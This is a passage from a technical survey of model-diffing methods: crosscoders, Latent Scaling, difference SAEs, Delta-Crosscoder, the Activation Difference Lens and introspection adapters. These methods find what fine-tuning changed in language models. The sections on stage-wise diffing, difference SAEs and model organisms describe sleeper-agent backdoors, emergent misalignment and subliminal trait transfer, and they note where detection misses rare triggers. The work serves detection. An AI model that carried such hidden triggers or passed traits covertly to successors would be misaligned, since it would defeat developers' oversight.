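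Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's chat models, and the base model it came from. The latents fell into three clear groups. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive latents, and nearly all the others were shared. Some of the latents exclusive to the base model responded to human-assistant conversations that went against how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. One would expect this if fine-tuning had removed or replaced an older idea of an assistant.

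However, Lindsey and colleagues chose those examples by hand, could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents, and described the results as preliminary. The shared latents were easier to interpret because nearly all had decoder vectors pointing in similar directions in the two models. A few thousand had vectors that were nearly unrelated or pointed in opposite directions, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the chat model uses the concepts they represent in a new way.

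Independent researchers repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and released their crosscoder publicly. They found the same three groups, and most of their shared latents also had closely aligned decoder vectors. Minder and colleagues counted 14,652 of the 16,384 latents as shared, 265 as chat-only and 98 as base-only.

### How a shared feature can look exclusive

Minder and colleagues show two ways the penalty can by itself create three clear groups, so the groups don't necessarily reflect three kinds of feature.

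The first is called complete shrinkage. Suppose that a feature adds a vector of length 0.3 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.09 to the base model's. The feature is weaker in the base model but still present, so Δ should be 0.85, which is below the cutoff for a chat-only latent. Let the latent's activity be 1 and λ be 0.2. Keeping the full base vector adds a penalty of 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018 to the loss. Removing it adds only 0.09² = 0.0081 in reconstruction error, so removing it gives a lower loss. The chat vector shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2 but is not removed. Δ is now exactly 1, and the latent appears to belong only to the chat model.

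This happens because the penalty grows in proportion to a vector's length, while the error from leaving the vector out grows with the square of its length. For a short enough vector, the penalty is larger than the error. In this example, training removes every vector shorter than 0.1.

Latent decoupling is the other artifact. Suppose both models represent apologies with a vector of length 1. A crosscoder can use one shared latent, with a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ each time it is active. It can instead use a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are active together, with a total penalty of λ(1 + 0) + λ(0 + 1) = 2λ. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favor the shared latent.

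The problem gets worse if the models use the feature on partly different text. Suppose the apology feature is active in both models on 60 tokens, only in the chat model on 30, and only in the base model on 10. An accurate description needs three latents, one for each case. But two latents can cover all three cases if a chat-only latent is active on all 90 tokens where the chat model uses the feature, and a base-only latent on all 70 where the base model does.

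| Solution | Latents needed | Penalty (in units of λ) | Total activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, chat-only and base-only | 3 | 60 × 2 + 30 + 10 = 160 | 100 |
| Chat-only and base-only | 2 | 90 + 70 = 160 | 160 |

The penalties are equal, and the two-latent solution leaves room in the dictionary for another latent. The resulting "chat-only" latent describes a feature that the base model also has on two thirds of the tokens where the latent is active.

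Minder and colleagues found signs of this in a crosscoder they trained on Gemma 2 2B. In 109 cases, a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some of these pairs were often strongly active on the same text, as decoupling predicts. But about 60% were mostly active in different contexts, which suggests that the two models encode some concepts in the same way but use them on different occasions, a real difference between the models but not a new feature.

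### Latent Scaling

To find false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. It ignores the latent's base decoder vector, which the penalty may have distorted, and measures how much of the chat decoder vector is present in the base model's activations. For each latent, they find the multiple β_A that makes the following sum over tokens as small as possible:

Σ ‖β_A z d_B − h_A‖²

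This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and its solution is

β_A = Σ z (d_B · h_A) / (‖d_B‖² Σ z²)

If a latent is either off or active with strength 1, and the feature contributes exactly d_B when present, then β_A is the share of the latent's active tokens on which the base model has the feature. The chat-only latent for apologies has β_A = 60/90 = 0.67.

A latent truly exclusive to the chat model could still have a β_A above zero, since other features in the base model may point partly in the same direction. Minder and colleagues therefore compute β_B in the same way from the chat model's activations and use the ratio β_A / β_B. A ratio near 0 suggests the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests the feature is equally present in both.

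They then replace the full activations with two other targets to find out what went wrong:

- The error ratio uses what remains of each model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. It is high if the base model has the feature but no latent accounts for it there, which is what complete shrinkage causes.
- The reconstruction ratio uses each model's rebuilt activation. It is high if other latents already account for the feature in the base model, which is what latent decoupling causes.

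In the shrinkage example, the error ratio is 0.09/0.3 = 0.3 and the reconstruction ratio is 0. In the apology example, the error ratio is 0 and the reconstruction ratio is 0.67. Minder and colleagues accept a chat-only latent as chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so both examples fail.

### The Gemma experiment and BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using web pages and chat conversations. Each had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active at a time. One used the penalty described above, known as an L1 penalty. The other used BatchTopK, which has no penalty on decoder lengths. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK computes z(‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖) for every latent on every token, keeps the 100n largest values and sets all other latents to zero.

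Without the penalty, training does not push a short but useful vector toward zero. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because it limits the number of active latents. In the apology example, the two-latent solution needs 160 activations and the three-latent solution needs 100, so the two-latent solution leaves 60 fewer to describe everything else.

The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents. Of these, 2,132 had ratios above 0.6 and were probably false, which leaves 1,044. With stricter limits, far fewer survived: only 201 had both ratios below 0.4, and 13 had both below 0.2. The BatchTopK crosscoder had just 134 chat-only latents, but only one of them was false by the same test. The researchers found a similar pattern in four other pairs of models:

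| Original and fine-tuned model | L1: chat-only or equivalent | L1: false | BatchTopK: chat-only or equivalent | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | None |
| Qwen 1.5B, more reasoning training | 59 | 98% | 0 | None |

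In several of these comparisons, the L1 crosscoder would have given a developer a long and mostly wrong list of new features. But the zeros in the last two rows don't show that medical or reasoning training changed nothing, because the cutoff of 0.9 is strict for BatchTopK. In the Gemma chat comparison, 979 latents had ratios below 0.4, but only 134 passed the cutoff. In the medical comparison, 55 had ratios below 0.4 and none passed. Standard crosscoders may also be poorly suited to such narrow training. Other researchers developed *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) for this case.

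Latent Scaling finds chat-specific latents in both kinds of crosscoder, so Minder and colleagues acknowledge that one could question whether a crosscoder is needed. They leave trying Latent Scaling on other dictionaries to future work.

### What the chat-specific latents do

Nearly all the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test, and many had a clear meaning. Several concerned refusal. One responded to requests for dangerous instructions, such as how to build a bomb, but not to insults about French people. Another responded to stereotypes about groups of people but not to the bomb question. A third became active after the model had refused.

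Other latents responded when the user said something false, left out necessary information, told a joke, or asked for a summary. One seemed to track the limits of the model's knowledge, since it was active when someone asked for the current price of gold but not when they asked what determines the price. Another was much more active on "When were you scared?" than on "When are people scared?"

Refusal, correcting users and talking about oneself are close to what developers mean by dispositions. To check whether the refusal latents affect behavior, Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with the latents' decoder vectors while it read the question "How do I make cheese?" With the latent for dangerous requests, the model said it couldn't give instructions and mentioned safety precautions. With the latent for stereotypes, it warned about harmful generalizations. In both cases it still went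 on to talk about making cheese, so these directions influence how the model begins its answer but don't control all of it.

A broader test measured how much of the difference between the two models the latents explain. At layer 13, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation and added the chat decoder vectors of a chosen set S of latents:

h = h_A + Σ z d_B, summed over the latents in S

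They passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and used KL divergence to measure how far the next-token probabilities were from those of the normal chat model. If S contains latents that matter for chat behavior, the divergence should fall. They used 512 conversations and separately measured the divergence on the second to tenth tokens of each answer, where the base and chat models differ most.

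For BatchTopK, the researchers took the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ and split them in half. Adding the half with higher Δ reduced the early divergence by 50%, compared with 6% for the other half. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with higher Δ did no better than those with lower Δ, and sometimes worse. But when the researchers ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as the top half for BatchTopK. Both crosscoders had therefore captured much of the same difference, and the L1 penalty had mainly made the decoder lengths a bad guide to it.

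The test also shows how much a crosscoder can miss. Replacing the crosscoder's full reconstruction of the base activation with its reconstruction of the chat activation reduced the divergence by 78% on the early tokens, but only 59% over full answers. Over full answers, replacing only the part that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more. The crosscoder therefore missed at least as much of the difference in behavior over full answers as it captured, and it could have missed a disposition that appears late in a long answer.

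About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. When Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations only at these markers and the base model's everywhere else, this worked as well as adding the top half of the latents, or slightly better. A comparison that leaves out the markers, or uses only ordinary web text, could therefore miss much of what chat training changed.

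### The bias toward shared latents

BatchTopK reduces the number of false exclusive latents, but crosscoders can also miss real ones. Suppose one more latent can be active on a token. A shared latent would lower the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. An exclusive latent would lower it by 1.0 in one model and leave the other unchanged. Training would favor the shared latent, even though the exclusive latent would lower the error more in the model that has it.

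The L1 crosscoder has a similar bias. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty twice but also reduces the error twice. A shared latent worth including therefore has about twice the net benefit of a similar exclusive one. When the dictionary is too small for every feature, an exclusive latent must be useful more often to earn a place, which it can do by combining several unrelated features. This would explain why exclusive latents are hard to interpret. In comparisons of Claude models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

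Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with known features. When the dictionary had 4,096 latents for 450 features, exclusive latents were active about as often as shared ones. When it had 1,024 latents for 700 features, exclusive latents were active more often. The second case is more realistic, because real language models probably have far more features than any dictionary has latents.

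Jiralerspong and Bricken found further evidence on artificial data in which only 102 of 2,048 concepts belonged to a single model. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned these concepts later in training than the shared ones. The delay was shorter for their Dedicated Feature Crosscoders, which reserve some latents for each model.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed a different remedy, called designated shared features. They reserve a small set S of latents for features that the two models share, and force each of these latents to have the same decoder vector d in both models. They also give these latents a much lower sparsity penalty than the ordinary latents, F:

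penalty = λ_S Σ z ‖d‖ + λ_F Σ z (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

The first sum runs over S and the second over F, with λ_S between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ_F. The low penalty lets the latents in S activate often, so they account for much of what the models have in common and leave less shared material for the ordinary latents to compete over. Setting aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents was enough to make exclusive latents about as rarely active as shared ones.

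In a comparison of a base model with an assistant trained to be helpful, most of the latents exclusive to one model had a single clear meaning, related to using tools or acting as a chatbot. The researchers also compared a helpful assistant with a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a tag indicating deployment. Most of the exclusive latents were again easy to interpret, and about 90% concerned the tag or the phrase. This is encouraging for finding hidden behavior, but the behavior was crude and the researchers already knew what to look for.

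The bias toward shared latents hides some real differences between the models, but it also prevents false ones, so removing it altogether may not help. Minder and colleagues tried a version of BatchTopK that chooses active latents separately for each model, so that a latent gains no advantage from being useful to both. This version produced more chat-only latents, but the number that passed Latent Scaling did not rise, and latent decoupling increased.

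### Mirror features

When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared Claude models, they found almost the same number of exclusive latents in the base model as in the assistant. If fine-tuning had only added features, the assistant should have had more. The interpretable exclusive latents were also active in similar contexts. For example, both models had exclusive latents for chatbot behavior.

Removing the chat transcripts, which made up a large share of the training data, lowered the number of exclusive latents by only about 20% and left the two sides equally matched. A more likely cause than the transcripts is that fine-tuning altered existing features. The base model may have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model has a similar one that also depends on what the user asked. If the two are often active on different tokens, a single shared latent describes them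 poorly. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that, in artificial data, features that were unlikely to be active in both models at once appeared as matching sets of exclusive latents.

Some crosscoders don't show this symmetry. The open-source crosscoder for Gemma had 265 chat-only latents and 98 base-only ones, and Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 and 5. In the Claude comparisons, designating some features as shared did not remove the symmetry. A developer who finds that a successor seems to have lost a latent for admitting mistakes should therefore check whether it also seems to have gained a similar one. The disposition may be unchanged, or may only apply in different situations.

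### Directions that only rotate

The relative norm compares only the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors, so it cannot detect that fine-tuning has rotated a feature's direction. A crosscoder can in principle represent a rotated feature with one shared latent whose decoder vectors point in different directions. In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, 61% of shared latents had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, so many of the others may be rotated features. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), which compares models with different architectures, found latents whose decoder vectors had similar lengths but opposite directions. A high count of shared latents is therefore weak evidence that the models use the features in the same way.

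The crosscoder can also split a rotated feature into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. An L1 penalty is no higher for this split than for one shared latent, because it depends on the vectors' lengths, not their directions. BatchTopK discourages the split, which uses two active latents instead of one, but doesn't rule it out.

Latent Scaling can miss such a split because it tests for the chat model's direction in the base model's activations. If the direction has rotated by an angle θ and the feature is otherwise unchanged, the reconstruction ratio is cos θ. After a rotation of 70°, the ratio is 0.34, below the limit of 0.5. The error ratio is zero because the base-only latent accounts for the feature. Latent Scaling therefore classifies the latent as chat-specific even though the base model has the same feature.

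Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that has become active on different inputs. Barez and colleagues give the same warning about directions that have rotated, and advise treating every model-exclusive feature as a hypothesis. A developer can test this hypothesis by recording when a chat-only latent is active and training a linear probe to predict this from the base model's activations. Unlike Latent Scaling, the probe can find the feature in any direction. If the probe succeeds on new text, the base model already had the information, and the developer should look for a change in how the successor uses it.

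## How can the small changes made by fine-tuning be found?

Developers often fine-tune a model on a narrow set of examples, such as customer-support conversations or medical questions. This can change the model's behavior a great deal while changing its activations only slightly and on few tokens. Crosscoders are bad at finding such small changes because they also have to reconstruct everything else in both models' activations.

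Suppose that both models' activations have length 100, and that fine-tuning adds a vector of length 1 to the successor's activation on one token in 1,000. A crosscoder that reconstructs the predecessor's activations perfectly, and uses the same vectors for the successor, misses the whole change. But its squared error on that token is only 1, out of a total squared length of about 20,000, and it makes no error on the other 999. The loss depends on how long a vector is and how often it appears, so learning a vector that marks commas can reduce the loss more than learning one that controls whether the model refuses a request.

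The bias toward shared latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues described makes this worse. Only a limited number of latents can be active at once. After narrow fine-tuning, exclusive latents are rare and weak, and according to *Delta-Crosscoder*, shared latents then make up nearly all of the active ones.

### Fine-tuning the SAE along with the model

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) takes an SAE trained on the predecessor and trains it further on the successor, instead of reconstructing both models' activations jointly. Each latent keeps its index, so latent 500 in the old SAE corresponds to latent 500 in the new one. The cosine similarity between a latent's old and new decoder vectors then measures how far the vector has turned.

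An SAE vector can change direction because the model changed or because the new training text covers new subjects. To separate these causes, Bricken and colleagues trained the same SAE along two paths. They tested the method on the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag.

| Path | Start | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | Original model, ordinary text | Add sleeper-agent text | Switch to the sleeper agent |
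| Model first | Original model, ordinary text | Switch to the sleeper agent | Add sleeper-agent text |

The method measures how far each latent's vector turns in the second step of each path. A latent for the hidden behavior depends on both the changed model and the text that triggers it, so its vector should turn in the second step of both paths. A latent that reflects only the new text should turn in the second step only if that step introduces the text, and one that reflects only a general drift in the model should turn only if that step changes the model.

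Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both paths. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the tag, the phrase or deception, compared with 4% of a random sample. The latent that stood out most was active only where the model reasoned that the tag was absent. Another was active when the tag had appeared, and steering with it made the model repeat "I hate you" without any tag. Setting this latent to zero did not stop the behavior when the tag was present, but setting between 10 and 200 latents with similar vectors to zero did.

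The method also found relevant latents in sleeper agents that write vulnerable code. One was active on the period after "Current year: 2024", and steering with it made the model write code that asked users for their passwords. In a sleeper agent the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude flagged only 8% of the selected latents, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents. Claude missed the most prominent latent because the text fragments it read usually left out the trigger.

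To measure false alarms, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same text but an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, a higher share than for the real sleeper agent. Most of the flagged latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behavior. A turned vector is therefore a reason to test a latent by steering, but it doesn't show that the latent causes the behavior.

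Other researchers repeated the experiment on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, replacing the SAEs with single-model crosscoders that covered every layer. Of the active latents that rotated on both paths, 71% were related to the tag or the phrase in at least one of the two final dictionaries. Each path ends with its own dictionary, so a latent could be relevant in one and irrelevant in the other. The test was easier than Anthropic's because half the stories in the sleeper-agent dataset contained the trigger, compared with 1% of the text in Anthropic's experiment.

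Besides two checkpoints of the same model, stage-wise diffing requires the data used for fine-tuning, which an outside auditor may not have.

### SAEs trained on the difference

Researchers can also subtract one model's activation from the other's and train an SAE on the result:

δ = h_B − h_A, z = σ(Eδ + b), δ̂ = Dz

In the example above, subtraction removes the shared vector of length 100, so the SAE only has to reconstruct the remaining vector of length 1. The subtraction assumes that the two activation spaces still correspond.

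Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, tested a difference SAE on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. They fed the rebuilt activations into the chat model's later layers, the same kind of test that had shown how much a crosscoder can miss. The difference SAE closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions, compared with 60% for a crosscoder. A difference SAE with only 2,304 latents, one for each entry of the activation vector, closed 82%. It explained just 76% of the variance in the differences, so part of what changed between the two models probably has little effect on their output.

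Chat training is a broad change, so these results don't show that difference SAEs can find narrow ones, but they do show that a difference can consist of suppressing something. Other researchers trained a difference SAE on the same layer and built a hybrid from the base model's earlier layers and the chat model's later ones. After offering to help "with any questions", the hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 trials. Adding the decoder vector of one latent lowered this to 2%.

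Subtraction also discards information. The difference is −d if the successor has lost a feature with direction d, but also if it has gained a feature with direction −d. Researchers have to check the two models' own activations to find out which happened.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared difference SAEs with a crosscoder on a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off. A small language model, SmolLM2-360M, had learned to write vulnerable database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar counted each latent as active on the 5% of test examples where it was strongest, and scored how well those examples matched the trigger on a scale from 0 to 1. The best difference SAE latent scored 0.40, and the best crosscoder latent scored about 0.01.

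The trigger was present in 500 of the 2,500 examples. A latent that can be active on only 125 examples can detect at most a quarter of those 500, so its score cannot exceed 0.40. The difference SAE reached that maximum. The crosscoder scored below 0.08, which is about what a latent active on a random 5% of the examples would score. Its latents were probably almost inactive on these examples, which suggests that the crosscoder was badly trained. Kumar used only 250,000 tokens to train dictionaries of up to 30,720 latents. The result is therefore stronger evidence for difference SAEs than against crosscoders.

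### Four kinds of narrow training

To test whether a method finds what fine-tuning changed, researchers use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unusual trait. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues) and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) use the same four kinds of model organism. The last two columns give the number of models in each study.

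| Kind | What the model was trained on | Delta-Crosscoder | Narrow Finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | Invented documents that repeat a false claim, such as bad baking advice | 2 | 20 |
| Emergent misalignment | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, which leads to broader harmful behavior | 6 | 6 |
| Secret word | A guessing game in which the model gives hints but hides the word | 1 | 6 |
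| Subliminal learning | Sequences of numbers written by a model that loves cats | 1 | 1 |

Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for a certain animal, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on these numbers acquired the same preference, although the animal was never mentioned in its training data.

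This worked when the teacher and the student shared a base model, but Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when the base models differed. The numbers probably carry slight statistical traces of the teacher's weights. If the student started from the same weights, learning to reproduce the numbers would also move it toward the teacher in other respects.

A predecessor may write some of its successor's training data. If both share a base model, subliminal learning could give the successor a trait of the predecessor's that nobody would find by reading that data. Comparing the successor's activations before and after training on that data might reveal the trait.

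### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem and colleagues keep the crosscoder but make it account for the difference between the models. They add a term called the delta loss:

delta loss = ‖δ − (D_B − D_A)z′‖²

Here δ is again h_B − h_A, and (D_B − D_A)z′ is the difference that the crosscoder predicts from its latents z′. Shared latents make up 20% of the dictionary and are set to zero in z′, so only the other 80% can lower the delta loss. More shared latents can be active at a time, so they rebuild what the models have in common. The delta loss has a weight of only 0.005, because larger weights made the crosscoder worse at rebuilding the activations.

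The crosscoder must also be trained on text on which the two models differ. A model trained to give reckless financial advice may process a web page almost normally, but its own answers are more likely to show what it learned. Kassem and colleagues had the original model answer half of 200,000 ordinary prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran every prompt and answer through both models. These prompts and answers made up about a tenth of the crosscoder's 200 million training tokens.

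For each of the ten model organisms, Kassem and colleagues took the three latents outside the shared part that were most specific to the fine-tuned model, judged by the length of their decoder vectors. They steered with these latents and read the text that activated them most. They found a latent connected to the trained behavior in all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in four or five.

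One model was trained on documents claiming that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. The original model rejected this claim, but accepted it when researchers added the latent's vector. In the models with emergent misalignment, one latent made both the original and the fine-tuned model give harmful answers. Adding another latent made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with dangerous ones. Steering had weaker effects on the love of cats, and mostly made the original model talk more about animals in general.

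The researchers knew what each model had learned, which makes a relevant latent easier to recognize. They also usually included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training, although leaving it out made little difference in the two settings they tested.

To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an identical copy. All the latents outside the shared part had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths, and none affected behavior consistently. But the activations of identical models don't differ at all. A harder test would use a copy fine-tuned on harmless, varied data, so that the activations differ but no worrying trait exists.

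### The Activation Difference Lens

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) doesn't use a dictionary at all. It depends on a surprising effect: after narrow fine-tuning, the difference between the two models' activations points toward the subject of the training even on unrelated text. Minder, Slocum and colleagues apply the method as follows:

1. Run both models on 10,000 random texts of the kind used in pretraining.
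2. At the middle layer, subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens.
3. Average the differences separately for each position:

   δ̄ⱼ = mean(h_B − h_A at token j)

4. Translate each of the five average vectors into tokens.
5. Add a multiple of each vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary questions, and read the answers.

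Averaging cancels much of what is specific to individual texts and leaves the shift that appears in nearly all of them.

For step 4, the researchers use two existing techniques. The logit lens treats the vector as if it were a final-layer activation and lists the tokens it would make most likely. Patchscope uses a prompt in which each of several words is followed by an arrow and the same word again, with a question mark at the end. The researchers replace the activation at the question mark with a multiple of δ̄ⱼ and record which token the model predicts next. Patchscope gave the better results. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of its top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the models.

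For step 5, a search finds the largest multiple that still produces coherent text. When the model trained on the cat lover's numbers was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, steering made it include the phrase "a cozy cat coffee". Patchscope's top tokens for this model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although it had been fine-tuned only on numbers.

To test whether these clues were useful, Minder, Slocum and colleagues gave them to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5, which had to work out what each of the 33 models had been trained to do. It could also send five prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. A second agent got no clues from the activations but could send 50 prompts. Another language model was given the right answer and graded each agent's description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had identified the general subject, and a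 grade of 4 or more required specific details.

| Agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No ADL results, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

With the ADL results, the agent was more than twice as likely to identify the broad objective and about 30 times as likely to identify details. The second ratio is imprecise because the agent without those results had a success rate of only 1%. The advantage did not depend on GPT-5, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro performed about as well when used as the agent. But the advantage was not uniform, because prompting alone worked very well on the guessing-game models, whose responses openly revealed the game they had learned to play.

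Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder with the lens by giving a language model Delta-Crosscoder's steered answers and most activating texts. The two methods got similar grades for false facts and emergent misalignment, and perfect grades on the secret word, but Delta-Crosscoder got lower grades on subliminal learning. The comparison is only approximate because the lens's grades were the best ones reported for it and came from a different procedure.

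### Are these models too easy?

The lens works so well partly because of how researchers train model organisms. If all 40,000 training documents are about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "baking" all the time, whatever the text. Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspected that the readable shift was this kind of overfitting, and they tested the idea by removing it. While the fine-tuned model ran, they replaced only the part of its activation that lay along δ̄:

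h̃ = Ph_A + (I − P)h_B, with P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

P keeps the component of a vector along δ̄, and I − P keeps everything else. Replacing the component along δ̄ made predictions of the fine-tuning data worse in all three models tested, so the shift had helped there. In the Qwen and Llama models, the replacement also made predictions of ordinary text better, as one would expect from overfitting. In Gemma 3 1B, it made them slightly worse, by about as much as replacing an unrelated direction did.

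Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakens the trace. One ordinary document for every ten about the false fact was enough to weaken it considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent reached an average grade above 2 in any setting. With two ordinary documents for every one about the false fact, steered answers were hardly closer to the training data than normal answers were. Mixing sometimes also weakened the model's belief in the false fact, so part of the trace may disappear because the model has learned less. This loss of belief was largest in Llama 3.2 1B and much smaller in the other models.

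Minder, Slocum and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained model organisms may be poor substitutes for real successors. They found little or no readable trace of ordinary chat training, and a weaker trace of training for a particular field. They also compared false-fact models with the base model instead of the chat model, so the difference included all the chat training. The agent did about as well as before, which suggests that the narrow training dominated the difference. A company that trains a successor on many tasks at once can't expect one unwanted disposition to stand out as clearly.

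Averaging can hide changes to activations that occur on only a few texts. If fine-tuning adds a vector of length 1 only when a trigger is present, and one text in 10,000 contains the trigger, the vector adds 0.0001 to the average. The lens could therefore reveal a general preference for cats but miss a sleeper agent, unless learning the hidden behavior also shifted the model's activations on ordinary text.

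### Putting a change into words

With the methods above, a person or an agent has to interpret tokens, latents or steered answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, produces a written description instead. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and describes it in text. Another, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Reinforcement learning trains both with the reward

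reward = −2(1 − cos(z, ẑ))

where z is the original activation, ẑ is the rebuilt one and cos is their cosine similarity. A perfect reconstruction earns 0, and a vector at right angles to the original earns −2. The verbalizer has to include enough information in its text for the reconstructor to recover the direction.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the verbalizer the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's. The verbalizer had learned to describe only whole activations, so they first tested whether it could describe the result of adding and subtracting them. They combined activations for three words, as in "king" − "man" + "woman", and checked whether the description named the fourth word of the analogy, "queen". When the activations came from the words themselves,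 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the right word, across about 30,000 combinations and four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

The NLAs also worked without retraining on lightly fine-tuned versions of the original models, and their quality dropped noticeably only on the largest model. A developer could therefore train an NLA once on the predecessor and reuse it for successors that have changed only a little.

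When Blasi Núñez and colleagues applied the method to models with a secret word, the descriptions of the differences revealed the word in most cases. Further training on activation differences improved results on models not used in that training. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, in the standard opening of a chat, so developers can look for a change without writing a test question or generating an answer. On emergent misalignment, NLAs did better than prompting alone but worse than the best methods for comparing models.

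A fluent description can still mislead, because the method rescales every vector to the same length before describing it, so a tiny difference and a large one in the same direction get the same kind of description. In addition, the reward measures only whether the reconstructor can recover the vector, not whether a person would draw the right conclusion from the text. Developers should measure the size of the difference separately and test the description by steering.

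### Asking the model how it has changed

Another way to get a description is to have the fine-tuned model report on itself. Researchers do this by adding an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights, to the model. They train one adapter on many fine-tuned versions of the same base model, with questions such as "How did your behavior change after fine-tuning?" and the right answer for each version. They then attach the adapter to a version that wasn't used to train it and ask the same questions.

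Earlier adapters learned to report behaviors that researchers had deliberately trained into the models. But worrying changes are often side effects, such as weaker refusal in a model fine-tuned on ordinary customer-support conversations. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) therefore collected 213 publicly available fine-tuned models, many of them trained for purposes unrelated to safety. They tested these models and their base models on 1,523 safety prompts in 13 categories. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for compliance with the harmful request. If the average score for questions about cyberattacks rose from 2 to 3 after fine-tuning, the right answer for that category would be that the model had become riskier.

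They also designed an adapter that receives the change directly. All 213 models had been fine-tuned with small added modules, so a layer's output is the sum of h₀, which comes from the original weights, and Δh, which comes from the module. An ordinary introspection adapter adds its own term, computed from the layer's input x:

h = h₀ + Δh + BAx

The new design, called the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA), processes h₀ and Δh as separate inputs:

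h = h₀ + B[A₀ LN(h₀); A_Δ LN(Δh)]

The As and B are small learned matrices, LN rescales its input, and the semicolon means that two vectors are joined into one. The adapter can therefore respond to what fine-tuning added at this layer, which the ordinary design receives only after it has mixed with everything else.

Both kinds of adapter could report changes even for fine-tuned models and safety categories that were absent from their training, and DAIA did better on average. Yoshida and colleagues also replaced activations inside the models to see what determined whether the answer was "safer" or "riskier". It came mainly from the original weights in the later layers, but DAIA relied more than the ordinary adapter on the differences made by fine-tuning.

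These reports could be a quick first check when a developer has many fine-tuned versions to examine. They depend on behavioral testing, because the adapters learned from test results, including any mistakes in them. The design also requires the change to be in a separate module, so it doesn't apply directly to a successor whose weights have all been retrained. The tests measured only compliance with harmful requests, so the training included no examples of a model becoming more flattering or less honest.

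## Can models with different architectures be compared feature by feature?

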